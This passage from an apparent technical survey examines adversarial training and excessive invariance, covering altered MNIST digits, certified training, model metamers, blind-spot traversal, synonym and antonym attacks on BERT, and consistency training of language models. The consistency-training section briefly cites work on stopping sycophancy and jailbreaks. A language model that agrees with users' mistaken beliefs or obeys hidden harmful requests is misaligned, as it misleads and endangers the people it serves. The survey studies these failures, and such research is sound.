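A better measure of distance would solve the problem, but building a perfect one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Tramèr and colleagues prove this for distances that are aligned with the oracle, meaning that every input is closer to all inputs with the same label than to any input with a different label. Given an aligned distance, we could keep one example of each digit and correctly classify any new image by giving it the label of the nearest example. Conversely, given a perfect classifier, we could build an aligned distance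 by setting the distance between two images to 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 otherwise.

Perfect alignment is a demanding standard, though, because it requires every 3, in any position and handwriting, to be closer to every other 3 than to any other digit. The proof doesn't rule out a distance that is imperfectly aligned but still much better than the ℓ∞ norm.

### Why test accuracy can stay high

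Training with a budget large enough to include real changes of label seems to lower accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, report that doubling the ℓ∞ budget from 8 to 16 (of 255) lowered the accuracy of PGD training on these images from 81.1% to 64.9%. They attribute such losses to a conflict in the objective, because an attack with the larger budget can make a frog look partly like a deer while the network is still trained to answer "frog". On MNIST, however, the network that Mądry and colleagues trained with a budget of 0.3 was almost as accurate on unaltered digits as their ordinary one.

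One reason is that MNIST images of different digits are far apart. With a perturbation budget of ε, a network can be robust around two images with different labels only if they are more than 2ε apart, because otherwise the same altered image could be made from either one. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, found that the closest pair of MNIST training images with different labels has an ℓ∞ distance of 0.737. A budget of 0.3 therefore causes no conflict between training images, since it requires a distance of only 0.6, but a budget of 0.4 requires 0.8, so at least one pair conflicts.

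Yang and colleagues prove that whenever classes are separated like this, some classifier is both accurate and robust, and they blame current training methods for the accuracy that robust networks lose. Their result is compatible with Tramèr and colleagues' argument, despite the apparent conflict, because Yang and colleagues measure only distances between images in a dataset. People can also read digits that would never appear in MNIST, where every digit is upright and centred. A readable 5 that is absent from the dataset could be within 0.3 of a 3 in the dataset, even if every 5 in the dataset is much further away. A classifier that is robust on the dataset would then get this 5 wrong.

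Separation between classes doesn't make a distance aligned either. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an image can be far from every other class and still be closer to one of them than to other images of its own class.

Empty space explains how a network can fit its training data with an excessive budget. For the network to also do well on test images, the data must contain features that predict the label and survive large attacks, even though they don't determine the label. Tramèr and colleagues call these *overly robust features*. Their example is the number of pixels brighter than 0.5, which predicts an 8 in MNIST fairly well. Since most pixels are near 0 or 1, changing each by up to 0.4 has little effect on the count. But people don't recognise an 8 by counting bright pixels. The non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues also predict the label without matching what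 people see, but tiny changes reverse them.

### A toy case

Tramèr and colleagues constructed a simple task to show how training can favour an overly robust feature. The correct label is the sign of x₁, which is always 0.5 or −0.5. A second feature, x₂, is always 1 or −1 and agrees with the label with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1 + \tfrac{1}{k}\Big)$$

In the real world, k is large and x₂ is almost useless. With k = 100, x₂ agrees with the label 50.5% of the time. But people who assemble datasets tend to leave out unusual cases, which can strengthen accidental correlations. A lower k in the training and test data represents this effect. With k = 1.1, x₂ agrees with the label about 95% of the time.

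The task also has d weak features, each with an average of only ±1/√d, which together predict the label well. The most accurate classifier on this data uses them because a small fraction of the training labels are wrong and x₁ alone doesn't determine the label in every case. The numbers below leave out these wrong labels. Like ordinary networks, this classifier is too sensitive. With d = 10,000, changes on the order of 0.01 to every weak feature are enough to fool it.

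Now suppose engineers train the model against an ℓ∞ adversary with ε = 0.99. The adversary can move x₁ to 0 for every input, which erases the information in x₁, and can easily make the weak features of one class look like those of the other. But it can lower x₂ from 1 only to 0.01, or raise it from −1 only to −0.01, so the sign of x₂ is the only information that survives.

| Classifier | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, ε = 0.99, original labels | Accuracy, ε = 0.99, correct labels |
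|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of x₁ | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Sign of x₂ | 95% | 95% | 0% |

Adversarial training tries to raise the values in the middle column. In that column, the perfect classifier is always wrong, because the adversary changes the sign of x₁, which changes the correct label but not the training label. The last column uses the correct label of each altered input. By that measure, the classifier that relies on x₂ is always wrong under attack, since the adversary can flip the correct label without changing the prediction.

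The budget doesn't have to be as extreme as 0.99. Under the rule for linear classifiers, an ℓ∞ budget of ε eliminates features weaker than ε. Since x₁ has strength 0.5 and x₂ about 0.91, any budget between these values makes a linear classifier drop x₁, which defines the label, and keep x₂, which is only correlated with it. At 0.99, a linear classifier trained with the logistic loss would drop both. The result in the table is based on the number of errors rather than the logistic loss, and a network would have to learn to respond sharply as x₂ crosses zero to achieve it.

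Moayeri and colleagues also found that adversarial training can favour spurious features, but in their linear model the attack left the correct label unchanged, whereas in the toy case here it changes the label. Because the toy case is constructed, it shows that this effect can occur, but not how often.

### Turning one digit into another

To find out whether real networks behave this way, Tramèr and colleagues altered MNIST test images until people saw a different digit. They drew 100 test images at random and used an automated procedure:

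1. Take a test image, such as an 8, and all the training images of other digits.
2. Rotate these training images by up to 20 degrees, shift them by up to 6 pixels, shear them by up to 20% and resize them by up to 50%.
3. Choose the result that is closest to the test image.
4. Change the test image so that it looks more like the chosen one.

For an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the last step moves each pixel at most ε towards its value in the chosen image. The researchers fixed the target digits in advance, for example by always turning a 1 into a 7 or a 4, because this gave more convincing results. For the ℓ0 norm, which counts how many pixels change, the procedure groups the important differences into regions and tries every combination. A generative network then estimates which result looks most like the new digit. This removes unnecessary changes, and the successful examples altered an average of 25.9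 of the 784 pixels.

The procedure doesn't depend on the classifiers, so all of them are tested on the same images. One of the researchers also altered 50 test images by hand in an image editor that enforced the limits. Then 40 people each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. An alteration counted as a success if at least 70% of the people who saw it chose the same new digit.

| Alteration | Success rate |
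|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 55% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3, automated | 21% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.4, automated | 37% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.4, by hand | 88% |

All evaluators agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on the other two. The gap between 37% and 88% suggests that the automated procedure misses most of the label changes possible within a budget of 0.4.

Some of the reported success rates are probably higher than the 70% rule would give. For the ℓ0 images, Tramèr and colleagues report 55 with a new label, 34 with the old one and 18 without a consensus, which adds up to 107. Jacobsen and colleagues give 48, 34 and 18, which adds up to 100. They also count 14 successes for the ℓ∞ images at 0.3, although their table gives 21%. The higher figures may count every image where the most common answer was a new digit. Both papers used that looser rule to choose images for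 testing the classifiers.

### How often the networks agreed with people

Tramèr and colleagues compared an undefended network with five robust ones on only the automatically altered images that people had given a new label. Two of the robust networks were trained with PGD. The other three were ℓ0-Sparse, which is built to resist changes to a few pixels; ABS, which compares an image with a learned model of each digit; and Binary-ABS, which does the same after turning every pixel black or white. The table shows how often each network gave the new label. An asterisk means the alteration was outside the limit the defence was designed for.

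| Network | ℓ0 | ℓ∞, ε = 0.3 | ℓ∞, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| ℓ0-Sparse | 38% | 19%* | 27%* |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| PGD, ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 | 56%* | 0% | 16%* |
| PGD, ℓ2 budget of 2 | 27%* | 5%* | 19%* |

Every network agreed with people on 99% of unaltered images, but on the altered images every robust network agreed with them less often than the undefended one did. Agreement is higher at 0.4 than at 0.3 because a larger change is also more likely to alter a network's prediction.

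Binary-ABS can miss a change of digit because it rounds every pixel at 0.5. If someone draws extra strokes on a 1 by raising black pixels from 0 to 0.4, a person can see a grey 4, but rounding returns those pixels to 0 and leaves the original 1. The same rounding makes the network robust in the usual sense. Binary-ABS kept 60% accuracy against ordinary attacks at ε = 0.4, measured with the original labels, yet it agreed with people on only 8% of the images whose digit had changed.

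The middle column covers only about 21 images and the last column about 37, so the 8% in the last column is three images.

The results also depend heavily on the choice of undefended network. In the earlier paper by Jacobsen and colleagues, the undefended network agreed with people on only 54% of the ℓ0 images, slightly less than ABS and the ℓ∞-trained PGD network, and on none of the ℓ∞ images. The robust networks' ℓ0 results were the same as in the table. The later comparison used a ResNet-18, so its architecture may explain part of the gap. Because three of the five defences don't use adversarial training, the table is better evidence about robustness in general than about adversarial training.

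A better test changes only the training budget. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks with the same architecture using ℓ∞ budgets from 0 to 0.4, and found that larger budgets made the networks' labels match people's labels less often on the ℓ∞ examples. They saw the same trend when they trained with ℓ1 budgets from 0 to 15 and tested on the ℓ0 examples. Even networks trained with ℓ∞ budgets below 0.1 were more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than an undefended network.

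The added invariance also extended to larger changes than the protection did. A network trained with a budget of 0.2 classified only 6% of images correctly under a PGD attack with a budget of 0.3. Yet when a change of 0.3 or more turned an image into a different digit, this network kept its original prediction more often than an undefended network did.

The same researchers wrote both papers, so an independent check is valuable. In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and tested it before and after adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3.

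| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 99.9% | 96.2% |
| PGD attack, ε = 0.3 | 0.0% | 88.9% |
| Handmade invariance-based examples | 80.0% | 57.9% |

The network had the same architecture before and after the training, so architecture can't explain the drop in agreement from 80.0% to 57.9%. The handmade images came from Tramèr and colleagues, so the result confirms the effect of the training but isn't a new test of the images. Rauter and colleagues also dispute the labels the automated procedure assigns to its images. They tried training on both kinds of adversarial example together.

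### A guarantee for the wrong label

Certified training can guarantee excessive invariance. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained a network this way on MNIST with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4. They proved that for 87.94% of the test images, no change within that budget could move the prediction away from the original label.

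Tramèr and colleagues ran the network on all 100 of their automated examples at ε = 0.4, including those that hadn't changed the label people gave. The network's prediction matched the original MNIST label for 96% of them, as expected from the guarantee, but matched the label people gave the altered image for only 63% (60% in the paper's introduction). On the 50 handmade examples, its prediction matched people's labels 12% of the time.

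These figures are almost exactly what a network would score if it never changed its prediction. The automated alterations changed the digit in 37% of cases, which leaves 63%, and the handmade ones in 88%, which leaves 12%. The difference between 63% and 12% therefore reflects how often each method changed the digit, and isn't evidence that the network treated the two sets differently. The 12% score is no better than chance, as Tramèr and colleagues say, but the network reliably keeps its original prediction rather than guessing.

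The guarantee is mathematically correct, and it means that the prediction will stay the same throughout the allowed region. That prediction can be accurate throughout the region only if the correct label also stays the same, but with a budget of 0.4 on MNIST, it often changes.

### Were the budgets simply too large?

An overly large budget is only part of the problem. A budget of 0.4 is not far below the point at which an adversary can turn every MNIST image grey, and Tramèr and colleagues want researchers to choose budgets more carefully. But between a fifth and a quarter of their alterations changed the digit even at 0.3, which was a standard budget for MNIST. A smaller budget also leaves more harmless changes uncovered, such as the one-pixel shift.

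Their stronger reply is that the harm appeared even with budgets below 0.1. This counts against the objection, but the four-step argument doesn't explain it either, because if no digit turns into another within 0.1, training never uses a wrong label. Perhaps training with a small budget already moves the network towards more stable features, some of which happen to be overly robust. That would fit the toy case, but nobody has shown that it happened. The harm from large budgets follows from the training objective, but the harm from small budgets is so far only an observation about MNIST networks.

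The usual budget of 8/255 may be too large on CIFAR-10 as well. In a small study with three human raters and GPT-4, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, 2024) judged that 727 of 10,000 test images attacked at that budget no longer matched their labels. Addepalli and colleagues, by contrast, say that changes up to this size are imperceptible and leave the correct label the same.

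### Is MNIST a special case?

Jacobsen and colleagues concede that MNIST, a dataset of small, clean images, is usually a poor choice for studying adversarial examples. They chose it because it was the only dataset on which researchers considered the problem close to solved. They also argue that if norm-based defences work anywhere, they should work on MNIST, because its pixels are almost all either black or white and its classes are well separated.

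This is good evidence against the claim that robust MNIST networks classify digits the way people do, but weaker evidence that the same effect occurs elsewhere. MNIST's classes are widely separated, which helps a network satisfy an excessive perturbation budget without losing test accuracy. When classes are harder to separate, as in CIFAR-10, an excessive budget seems to lower accuracy enough for engineers to notice. Results on MNIST may therefore overstate how easily excessive invariance goes unnoticed.

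The experiment would also be hard to repeat with the hospital's mortality model. People can see that an altered 3 is now a 5, but they can't say as confidently that a patient with an altered record would have died. Doctors could judge some extreme changes, but for most changes nobody could provide the correct label.

### Do examples outside a defence's limits count?

Many of the worst results in the table come from changes that the defence was never meant to handle. For instance, the network trained with an ℓ2 budget of 2 agreed with people on only 27% of the ℓ0 images, but it was not trained to resist ℓ0 changes. Tramèr and colleagues mark such results and say that no one should read them as attacks on the defence.

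Their main claim still holds without these results. In the remaining entries, each robust network still agreed with people less often than the undefended ResNet-18 did, and the handmade images at 0.4 were within the limit for which Zhang and colleagues had certified their network. The marked results are also still relevant to what a network relies on. Whether an image is a fair attack depends on what was claimed for the defence, but a network that classifies a clear 5 as a 3 is ignoring something important either way.

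### What data augmentation can do

The toy case suggests that engineers who know x₂ shouldn't affect the label can remedy the problem by randomising x₂ during training. A network then gains nothing by relying on x₂. With a budget of 0.99, no classifier would do well on the training objective any more, so the failure to learn would reveal that the budget was too large.

Tramèr and colleagues tried a version of this on MNIST, using rotations and shifts as the changes that shouldn't matter. For each training image, they sampled 10 small rotations and shifts, ran 40 steps of PGD on each result and trained on the most harmful one. Larger budgets made it harder for the network to be robust to this combination, as they had expected. Training with budgets of 0.25 or more converged only if they began at 0.2 and raised the budget in steps.

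On the invariance-based examples with ε = 0.4, networks trained in this way agreed with people more often than those trained without the rotations and shifts. Even with these transformations, however, networks trained with large budgets still did worse than an undefended one. The test may also overstate the benefit, because the researchers had used rotations and shifts to build the examples. A network trained on the same transformations might do less well on examples built differently.

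## Do adversarially trained networks have more invariances overall, or fewer?

Jacobsen and colleagues showed that robust MNIST networks sometimes keep the same prediction when an image is altered to show a different digit, but they showed this only for altered images that stayed close to the original. Ordinary networks also have many invariances to much larger changes, so we can't tell from the MNIST results whether adversarial training adds more invariances than it removes.

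Counting invariances doesn't distinguish adversarially trained networks from others. Suppose a network takes 784 inputs and outputs its confidence that an image shows a goose. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) explain in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* that a small step perpendicular to the gradient leaves the confidence almost unchanged. There are 783 independent perpendicular directions, with or without adversarial training. Networks can differ only in which changes barely affect the output, how large those changes can be, and whether they matter to people.

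### Ordinary networks already ignore too much

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) studied networks without adversarial training. They built an invertible network, which has as many outputs as inputs and can run backwards to recover the input. For example, with 784 inputs and ten classes, ten outputs would be the class scores, and the other 774 would not affect the prediction. The network's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, close to the 30.4% of a ResNet-18.

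To find its invariances, they took the class scores z_s from one image x and the leftover outputs z_n from another image x′, then ran the network F backwards:

$$x^{*} = F^{-1}\big(z_s(x),\, z_n(x')\big)$$

The resulting image has exactly the same class scores as x but looks like x′. On ImageNet, all 1,000 scores stayed the same even though the image showed a different object. A gradient search found the same failure in a ResNet-152, which is not invertible, so invertibility doesn't explain it.

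Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training loss, cross-entropy. Write I(y; z) for the mutual information between the label y and some outputs z, meaning how much z reduces our uncertainty about y. Because an invertible network loses nothing,

$$I(y;x) = I(y;z_s) + I(y;z_n \mid z_s)$$

If the scores already predict the label, the last term is zero, and making the scores depend on more features gains nothing. The leftover outputs may still contain the same information in another form. A separate classifier that used only these outputs was more accurate than the network's own scores.

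To show the danger, they added to each MNIST training image a single pixel whose position revealed the digit. A ResNet made no errors on the training images, but it misclassified 73.8% of test images without the pixel. When the clue was a background texture instead, the error rate was 87.8% on test images that paired textures with digits at random.

As a remedy, they proposed training a second classifier to predict the label from the leftover outputs, while training the network to make that classifier fail. This forces class information into the scores. In the invertible network, the error rate fell from 57.1% to 34.7% in the pixel test and from 73.7% to 60.0% in the texture test. These are large improvements, but the network still often relied on the planted clue.

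### Ignoring a change or cancelling it

A model's output can stay the same when a feature changes, either because the model doesn't use that feature or because a change in another feature cancels the effect. Cancellation can happen in the Gaussian example of Ilyas and colleagues, where the ordinary classifier has a weight of 1 on a coarse feature and 20 on a fine one. If the coarse feature goes from 1 to −1, the score falls by 2, but raising the fine feature by 0.1 restores it. That increase is one standard deviation of the fine feature, and a change that small could easily go unnoticed.

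After adversarial training, the weights are 0.84 and 1.46, and restoring the score takes a rise of 1.15, more than eleven standard deviations. Each classifier still has one direction in which the score stays constant, but a tiny change in one feature can no longer offset a large change in the other. Adversarial training can therefore remove invariances that depend on cancellation. If the perturbation budget is too large, it can also reduce a useful feature's weight to zero, and that feature can then change without affecting the score.

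Jacobsen and colleagues point out that the same altered image can show either excessive sensitivity or excessive invariance, depending on the reference image. Suppose someone alters a photograph of a dog imperceptibly and the network now calls it a goose. Compared with the original photograph, the network is too sensitive, because its prediction changed when it should have stayed the same. But it is also too invariant, because it gives the altered dog the same label as a photograph of a goose. When there is no limit on the size of a change, making a network less sensitive around dogs also removes some of its excessive invariance around geese.

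### Matching a robust network's representation

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, tested how easily different-looking images can share an internal representation. They defined the representation R(x) as the activations in the last hidden layer. Starting from one photograph, x₁, they used gradient descent to bring its representation close to that of another, x₂:

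$$\min_{\delta}\; \|R(x_1+\delta)-R(x_2)\|_2$$

With an ordinary ResNet-50, the altered image tended to look almost the same as x₁, although its representation was close to that of x₂. With a ResNet-50 trained against ℓ2 attacks, the altered image came to resemble x₂. This happened with different starting images, and even when x₂ belonged to a class absent from the training data.

Engstrom and colleagues then limited the size of δ. A very small change to the image could bring the ordinary network's representation close to the target. The robust network's representation could not closely match the target until the limit was much larger than the training budget. Adversarial training therefore made the representation more stable even against changes much larger than those used in training.

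A mismatched pair could exist even if a gradient search fails to find one. Engstrom and colleagues also relied on example images to show the resemblance, and asking people what they see would be a stronger test.

### What people recognise in metamers

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, ran such a test. A model metamer is an artificial input that produces nearly the same activations as a natural one at a chosen stage of a network. The researchers made each one as follows:

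1. Record the activations that a natural image produces at the chosen stage.
2. Start from random noise.
3. Adjust the noise by gradient descent until its activations match the recorded ones.
4. Keep the result only if the match is far better than chance and the network gives both images the same class.

People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. If a network ignores only what people ignore, they should recognise the object in every metamer.

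People recognised metamers from the early stages of ten ordinarily trained vision networks much better than metamers from the late stages, which they recognised at near chance. Many late-stage metamers looked like noise to people, although the networks classified them as easily as the natural images. Networks that learned without labels had the same problem. Texture bias doesn't explain it, because it also occurred in networks trained on images with altered textures, which reduces reliance on texture.

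Feather and colleagues also tested five adversarially trained vision networks. People recognised metamers from all five significantly more often than metamers from ordinary networks. Training with random changes of the same size didn't have this effect. In speech-recognition networks, training with adversarial changes to the sound wave made metamers easier to recognise in four of five cases, and training with adversarial changes to an internal representation of the sound had a larger effect. But even after adversarial training, people could not reliably recognise metamers from the networks' late stages.

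More robust models did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Across 26 vision models, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.73, but this mostly reflected the gap between models with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained models, the correlation was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two other networks, made robust by changes to their architecture, were about as robust as each other, but people recognised one network's metamers much more often than the other's. Adversarial training seems to make models' metamers more recognisable, but not only by making the models more robust.

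Metamers from a noise start test only some of a network's invariances. Someone who deliberately steers one photograph towards another may find different ones.

### Paths through a network's blind spots

Balasubramanian and colleagues did this with an algorithm they call level set traversal. A level set contains all inputs to which the network gives the same confidence for a class. Suppose the source image shows a goose and the target image shows a dog. The algorithm repeats these steps:

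1. Compute the gradient g of the loss for "goose" at the current image x.
2. Find the difference Δx between the dog photograph and x.
3. Subtract the part of Δx that is parallel to g, and move a fraction η of the way along the rest:

$$\Delta x_{\perp} = \eta\Big(\Delta x - \frac{\Delta x\cdot g}{\|g\|^2}\,g\Big)$$

4. Add a small change that raises the confidence in "goose", to make up for any loss caused by the curvature of the level set.
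5. Stop if the confidence has fallen too far below that of the source image.

The result usually looked like the dog, but the network still classified it as a goose with high confidence. Confidence also stayed high along the straight line from the source image to the result, which is not what happened with ordinary adversarial examples. When Balasubramanian and colleagues attacked one image so that the network gave it the class of another, confidence fell to nearly zero along the line between the two.

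They used about 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with five targets from other classes. The networks were a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer called DeiT-S, each with and without adversarial training at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. They measured confidence along the lines and also over triangles whose corners were a source image and two of the images produced from it.

| Network | Source image | Lines | Triangles | Distance of result from target |
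|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.008 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.029 |
| DeiT-S, ordinary | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.011 |
| DeiT-S, adversarial | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.046 |

The first three columns of numbers give average confidence in the source class. The last gives the root-mean-square difference per pixel, for pixel values from 0 to 1.

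Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes excessive invariance worse. The triangle results support this for the ResNet-50. Average confidence across the triangles rose from 0.56 to 0.83, even though confidence in the source images fell, and the share of each triangle with confidence within 0.1 of the source image's rose from 51% to 79%. The results for DeiT-S, a transformer, don't show a clear increase in invariance. The share within 0.1 fell from 67% to 43%, and confidence along the lines fell too, but the share within 0.3 rose slightly, from 73% to 76%.

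The distances in the last column suggest the opposite. The resulting images for the ordinary networks were closer to the target photographs, so these networks stayed confident in "goose" even when the picture was almost identical to the photograph of the dog. The images for the adversarially trained DeiT-S kept visible traces of the source image.

The correct confidence inside a triangle is also unclear. At the centre, the image is the average of a goose, something like a dog and something like a third object. High confidence there shows that the network is invariant, but if people can't agree on a label, it doesn't show that the invariance is excessive.

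### How far the findings conflict

These tests differ in what must stay the same and how much the image may change.

| Test | What must stay the same | Allowed change | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered MNIST digits | The predicted digit | Small, within a fixed limit | Networks miss more changes of digit |
| Matching representations | The last hidden layer | Limited, then unlimited | Matching images look more alike |
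| Metamers | One stage of the network | Unlimited, starting from noise | People recognise more of them |
| Blind spots | Confidence in one class | Unlimited, towards a chosen image | Mixed |

Results for a hidden layer don't show whether the final decision has become more or less invariant. In a feedforward network, two inputs with identical activations at one stage are identical at every later stage, so the decision has all the invariances of the last hidden layer and usually many more. A robust network may give a goose and a dog clearly different representations but still assign both to the same class. Engstrom and colleagues could therefore find fewer mismatched representations even if the final decision had become more invariant.

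The training budget matters as well. The blind-spot networks were trained with a budget of about 0.016 per pixel, while the MNIST experiments used budgets of up to 0.4, enough to turn one digit into another. A change of 0.016 rarely turns a goose into a dog, and training against it mostly removes the network's response to faint patterns, which can cancel the effect of a visible change on the network's output.

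Balasubramanian and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect that greater robustness creates new blind spots. A linear map can be more sensitive to input changes in some directions than in others. If the ratio between its largest and smallest sensitivities is large and fixed, reducing the largest also reduces the smallest. For example, if sensitivities of 10 and 0.1 shrink to 1 and 0.01, the network is more robust but barely responds to changes in one direction. But training could also reduce 10 to 1 and leave 0.1 unchanged, so this argument doesn't show that robustness must create new blind spots.

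Nobody has measured whether adversarially trained networks have more invariances overall or fewer, and the answer probably depends on the perturbation budget and the architecture. On balance, training with a small budget seems to make a network's invariances more like those of people, though many differences remain. A large budget can make the network ignore changes that alter an input's meaning.

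### Synonyms and antonyms

Text makes it easier to separate harmless changes from important ones, because words have known synonyms and antonyms. Chen, Ji and Evans (*Balanced Adversarial Training*, 2022) used these to test two language networks, BERT and RoBERTa, on two tasks. In MNLI, the network decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In QQP, it decides whether two questions mean the same thing.

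A synonym attack succeeds if replacing words with synonyms changes the model's prediction, and an antonym attack succeeds if replacing one word with its opposite does not change it. In one successful antonym attack, BERT classified "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" as a duplicate of a similar question, and still did so after "sameness" replaced "difference".

Chen and colleagues compared ordinary training with three alternatives. SAFER, a certified training method, randomly replaces words with close neighbours in a table of word meanings. A2T is a more conventional form of adversarial training, and balanced adversarial training is their own method. Each cell gives the success rate of antonym attacks, then that of synonym attacks, in per cent.

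| Training | BERT, MNLI | RoBERTa, MNLI | BERT, QQP | RoBERTa, QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.5 / 36.6 | 55.9 / 30.9 | 44.9 / 21.2 | 40.5 / 18.9 |
| A2T | 56.5 / 21.7 | 56.8 / 19.8 | 36.3 / 14.7 | 42.4 / 13.0 |
| SAFER | 63.3 / 10.6 | 67.2 / 10.0 | 50.1 / 4.8 | 46.1 / 4.9 |
| Balanced | 34.3 / 25.7 | 33.0 / 27.5 | 16.2 / 15.7 | 13.0 / 16.9 |

SAFER made the networks much more robust to synonym swaps but more likely to miss antonyms in all four cases. A2T had no consistent effect on antonyms. The success rate of antonym attacks barely changed on MNLI, while on QQP it fell for BERT and rose slightly for RoBERTa. The trade-off is clear for training on random synonym swaps but not for adversarial training in the narrow sense. A2T also gave less protection against synonym swaps, so a stronger version might have made the networks miss more antonyms.

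Balanced adversarial training uses both kinds of change. For a sentence x, it makes a version x_s with synonyms and a version x_a with an antonym. With d for the distance between two representations, one version of the method adds this term to the ordinary loss:

$$\max\big(0,\; d(x,x_s) + m - d(x,x_a)\big)$$

The term is zero only when the antonym version is at least a margin m further from the original than the synonym version is. This keeps the network from treating every small edit as harmless. Training with this term cut antonym success by more than a third in all four cases and left accuracy on unaltered text nearly the same, but it protected against synonyms much less than SAFER did.

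The labels in this experiment are only approximate, because Chen and colleagues assume that swapping a word for its antonym changes the correct answer, which they acknowledge isn't always true. If one sentence says "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun", changing "great" to "bad" may not affect whether another sentence about outdoor activities follows from it. The result also depends on the type of edit. When they added or removed a negation instead, SAFER showed a trade-off on QQP but no significant one on MNLI. The balanced method was trained on the same type of antonym swap used in the test, so it might do less well on other changes of meaning.

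### Consistency training in language models

Large language models can miss changes of meaning even without robustness training. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) altered programming tasks and ran the code that six leading models wrote for them on the original tests. With 90% of the prompt deleted, the code still passed in 85% of cases, perhaps because the models recognised a familiar problem. The models also often ignored edits that changed the task.

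Consistency training deliberately teaches a language model to ignore some differences between prompts. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, used it to stop models from agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs or obeying harmful requests hidden in special text. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, give a general form of the loss:

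$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\tau_1,\tau_2}\Big[d\big(f_\theta(x,\tau_1),\, f_\theta(x,\tau_2)\big)\Big]$$

Here τ₁ and τ₂ are two variations of a prompt x, f is the model's output or internal state, and d measures how much the results differ. The loss doesn't include a correct answer, so a model that gave every prompt the same response would minimise it.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, directly tested whether such training also makes models ignore helpful information. They used multiple-choice questions with a cue such as "I believe the answer is B". They trained two models, with 2 and 8 billion parameters, using each of four methods. Depending on the method, training made the model's words, internal activations, attention patterns or rate of choosing the suggested answer similar with and without the cue.

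All four training methods made the models follow wrong cues less often, but they reduced how often the models followed correct cues by about as much. The clearest comparison used questions that a model answered wrongly without a cue. Before training, the models followed both kinds of cue on more than half of these questions, and after training they followed both far less often. The drop for correct cues minus the drop for wrong cues was between −0.02 and 0.07, depending on the model and method.

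The training data help explain this, because only 239 of the 1,213 training cues (20%) named the correct answer. Random suggestions among four options would be correct 25% of the time, so it was reasonable for the model to learn to ignore the cues. The method that matches words also used the model's own answer without the cue as the target. For the smaller model, that answer was wrong in 144 of the 239 cases where the cue was correct, so training taught the model to keep a wrong answer despite a correct cue. This resembles adversarial training with too large a perturbation budget, which trains a network to keep the old label even after the perturbation has changed the digit.

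Gupta and colleagues tried to fix this by correcting the training targets when the cue was right. The model then kept more of its response to correct cues but also resisted wrong ones less. On the smaller model, correct cues still lost slightly more influence than wrong ones. Gupta and colleagues cite a more promising result by Wang and colleagues, whose models still benefited from correct cues after training that used cues that were correct half the time and rewarded correct answers.

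The new invariance also depended on the cue's position in the prompt. In training, the cue always came before the question. The effect mostly held when the cue came just before the answer options. It weakened when the cue came after them, though much less for one method on the larger model. When the cue came at the end of the prompt, two of the methods reduced the models' tendency to follow wrong cues by less than a tenth.

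It's debatable whether ignoring a correct cue is a mistake, because the cues gave no evidence and the models had no information about whether the person offering them was reliable. The experiment shows that the models didn't learn to judge suggestions, but not that they would ignore a user who gave a good reason. Gupta and colleagues tested only two fairly small models, which answered with a single letter and no written reasoning.

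Models can do better when the training data are labelled to show which differences matter. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differed only in a person's race or gender. They labelled each pair by whether the difference should affect the answer, and rewarded a 4-billion-parameter model for answering both prompts equally well only when it should not. Training on a mixture of pairs made the model more consistent without lowering the quality of its answers where race or gender mattered.

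The task was easier in one respect, because people can often tell from a prompt whether gender is relevant, but can't tell from a bare suggestion whether it is correct. The method also depends on people agreeing about the labels, which Demir and colleagues acknowledge are contestable. Ordinary reinforcement learning increased unwanted differences in how the model responded to the two groups, and the new methods slowed this increase but did not prevent it.

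## Do the changes in reliance distort explanations of the model?

After adversarial training, a hospital may find that missing-value indicators have almost disappeared from the explanations of its mortality model. This could mislead its doctors in three ways:

1. The explanation is right about the network, but doctors read it as a fact about patients. The network has stopped using the indicators, and the doctors conclude that missing tests have nothing to do with the risk of death.
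2. The explanation is wrong about the network. The network still uses the indicators, but the explanation method doesn't detect this.
3. The explanation is right about the network but hides redundant features. The network uses one of four liver tests that doctors usually order together, and the doctors conclude that the other three carry no information.

The explanation method is at fault only if it describes the network incorrectly. Doctors could make the other two mistakes even with a perfect method, because an accurate description of one network doesn't show what another network could learn from the same patients.

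### A correct explanation of a changed network

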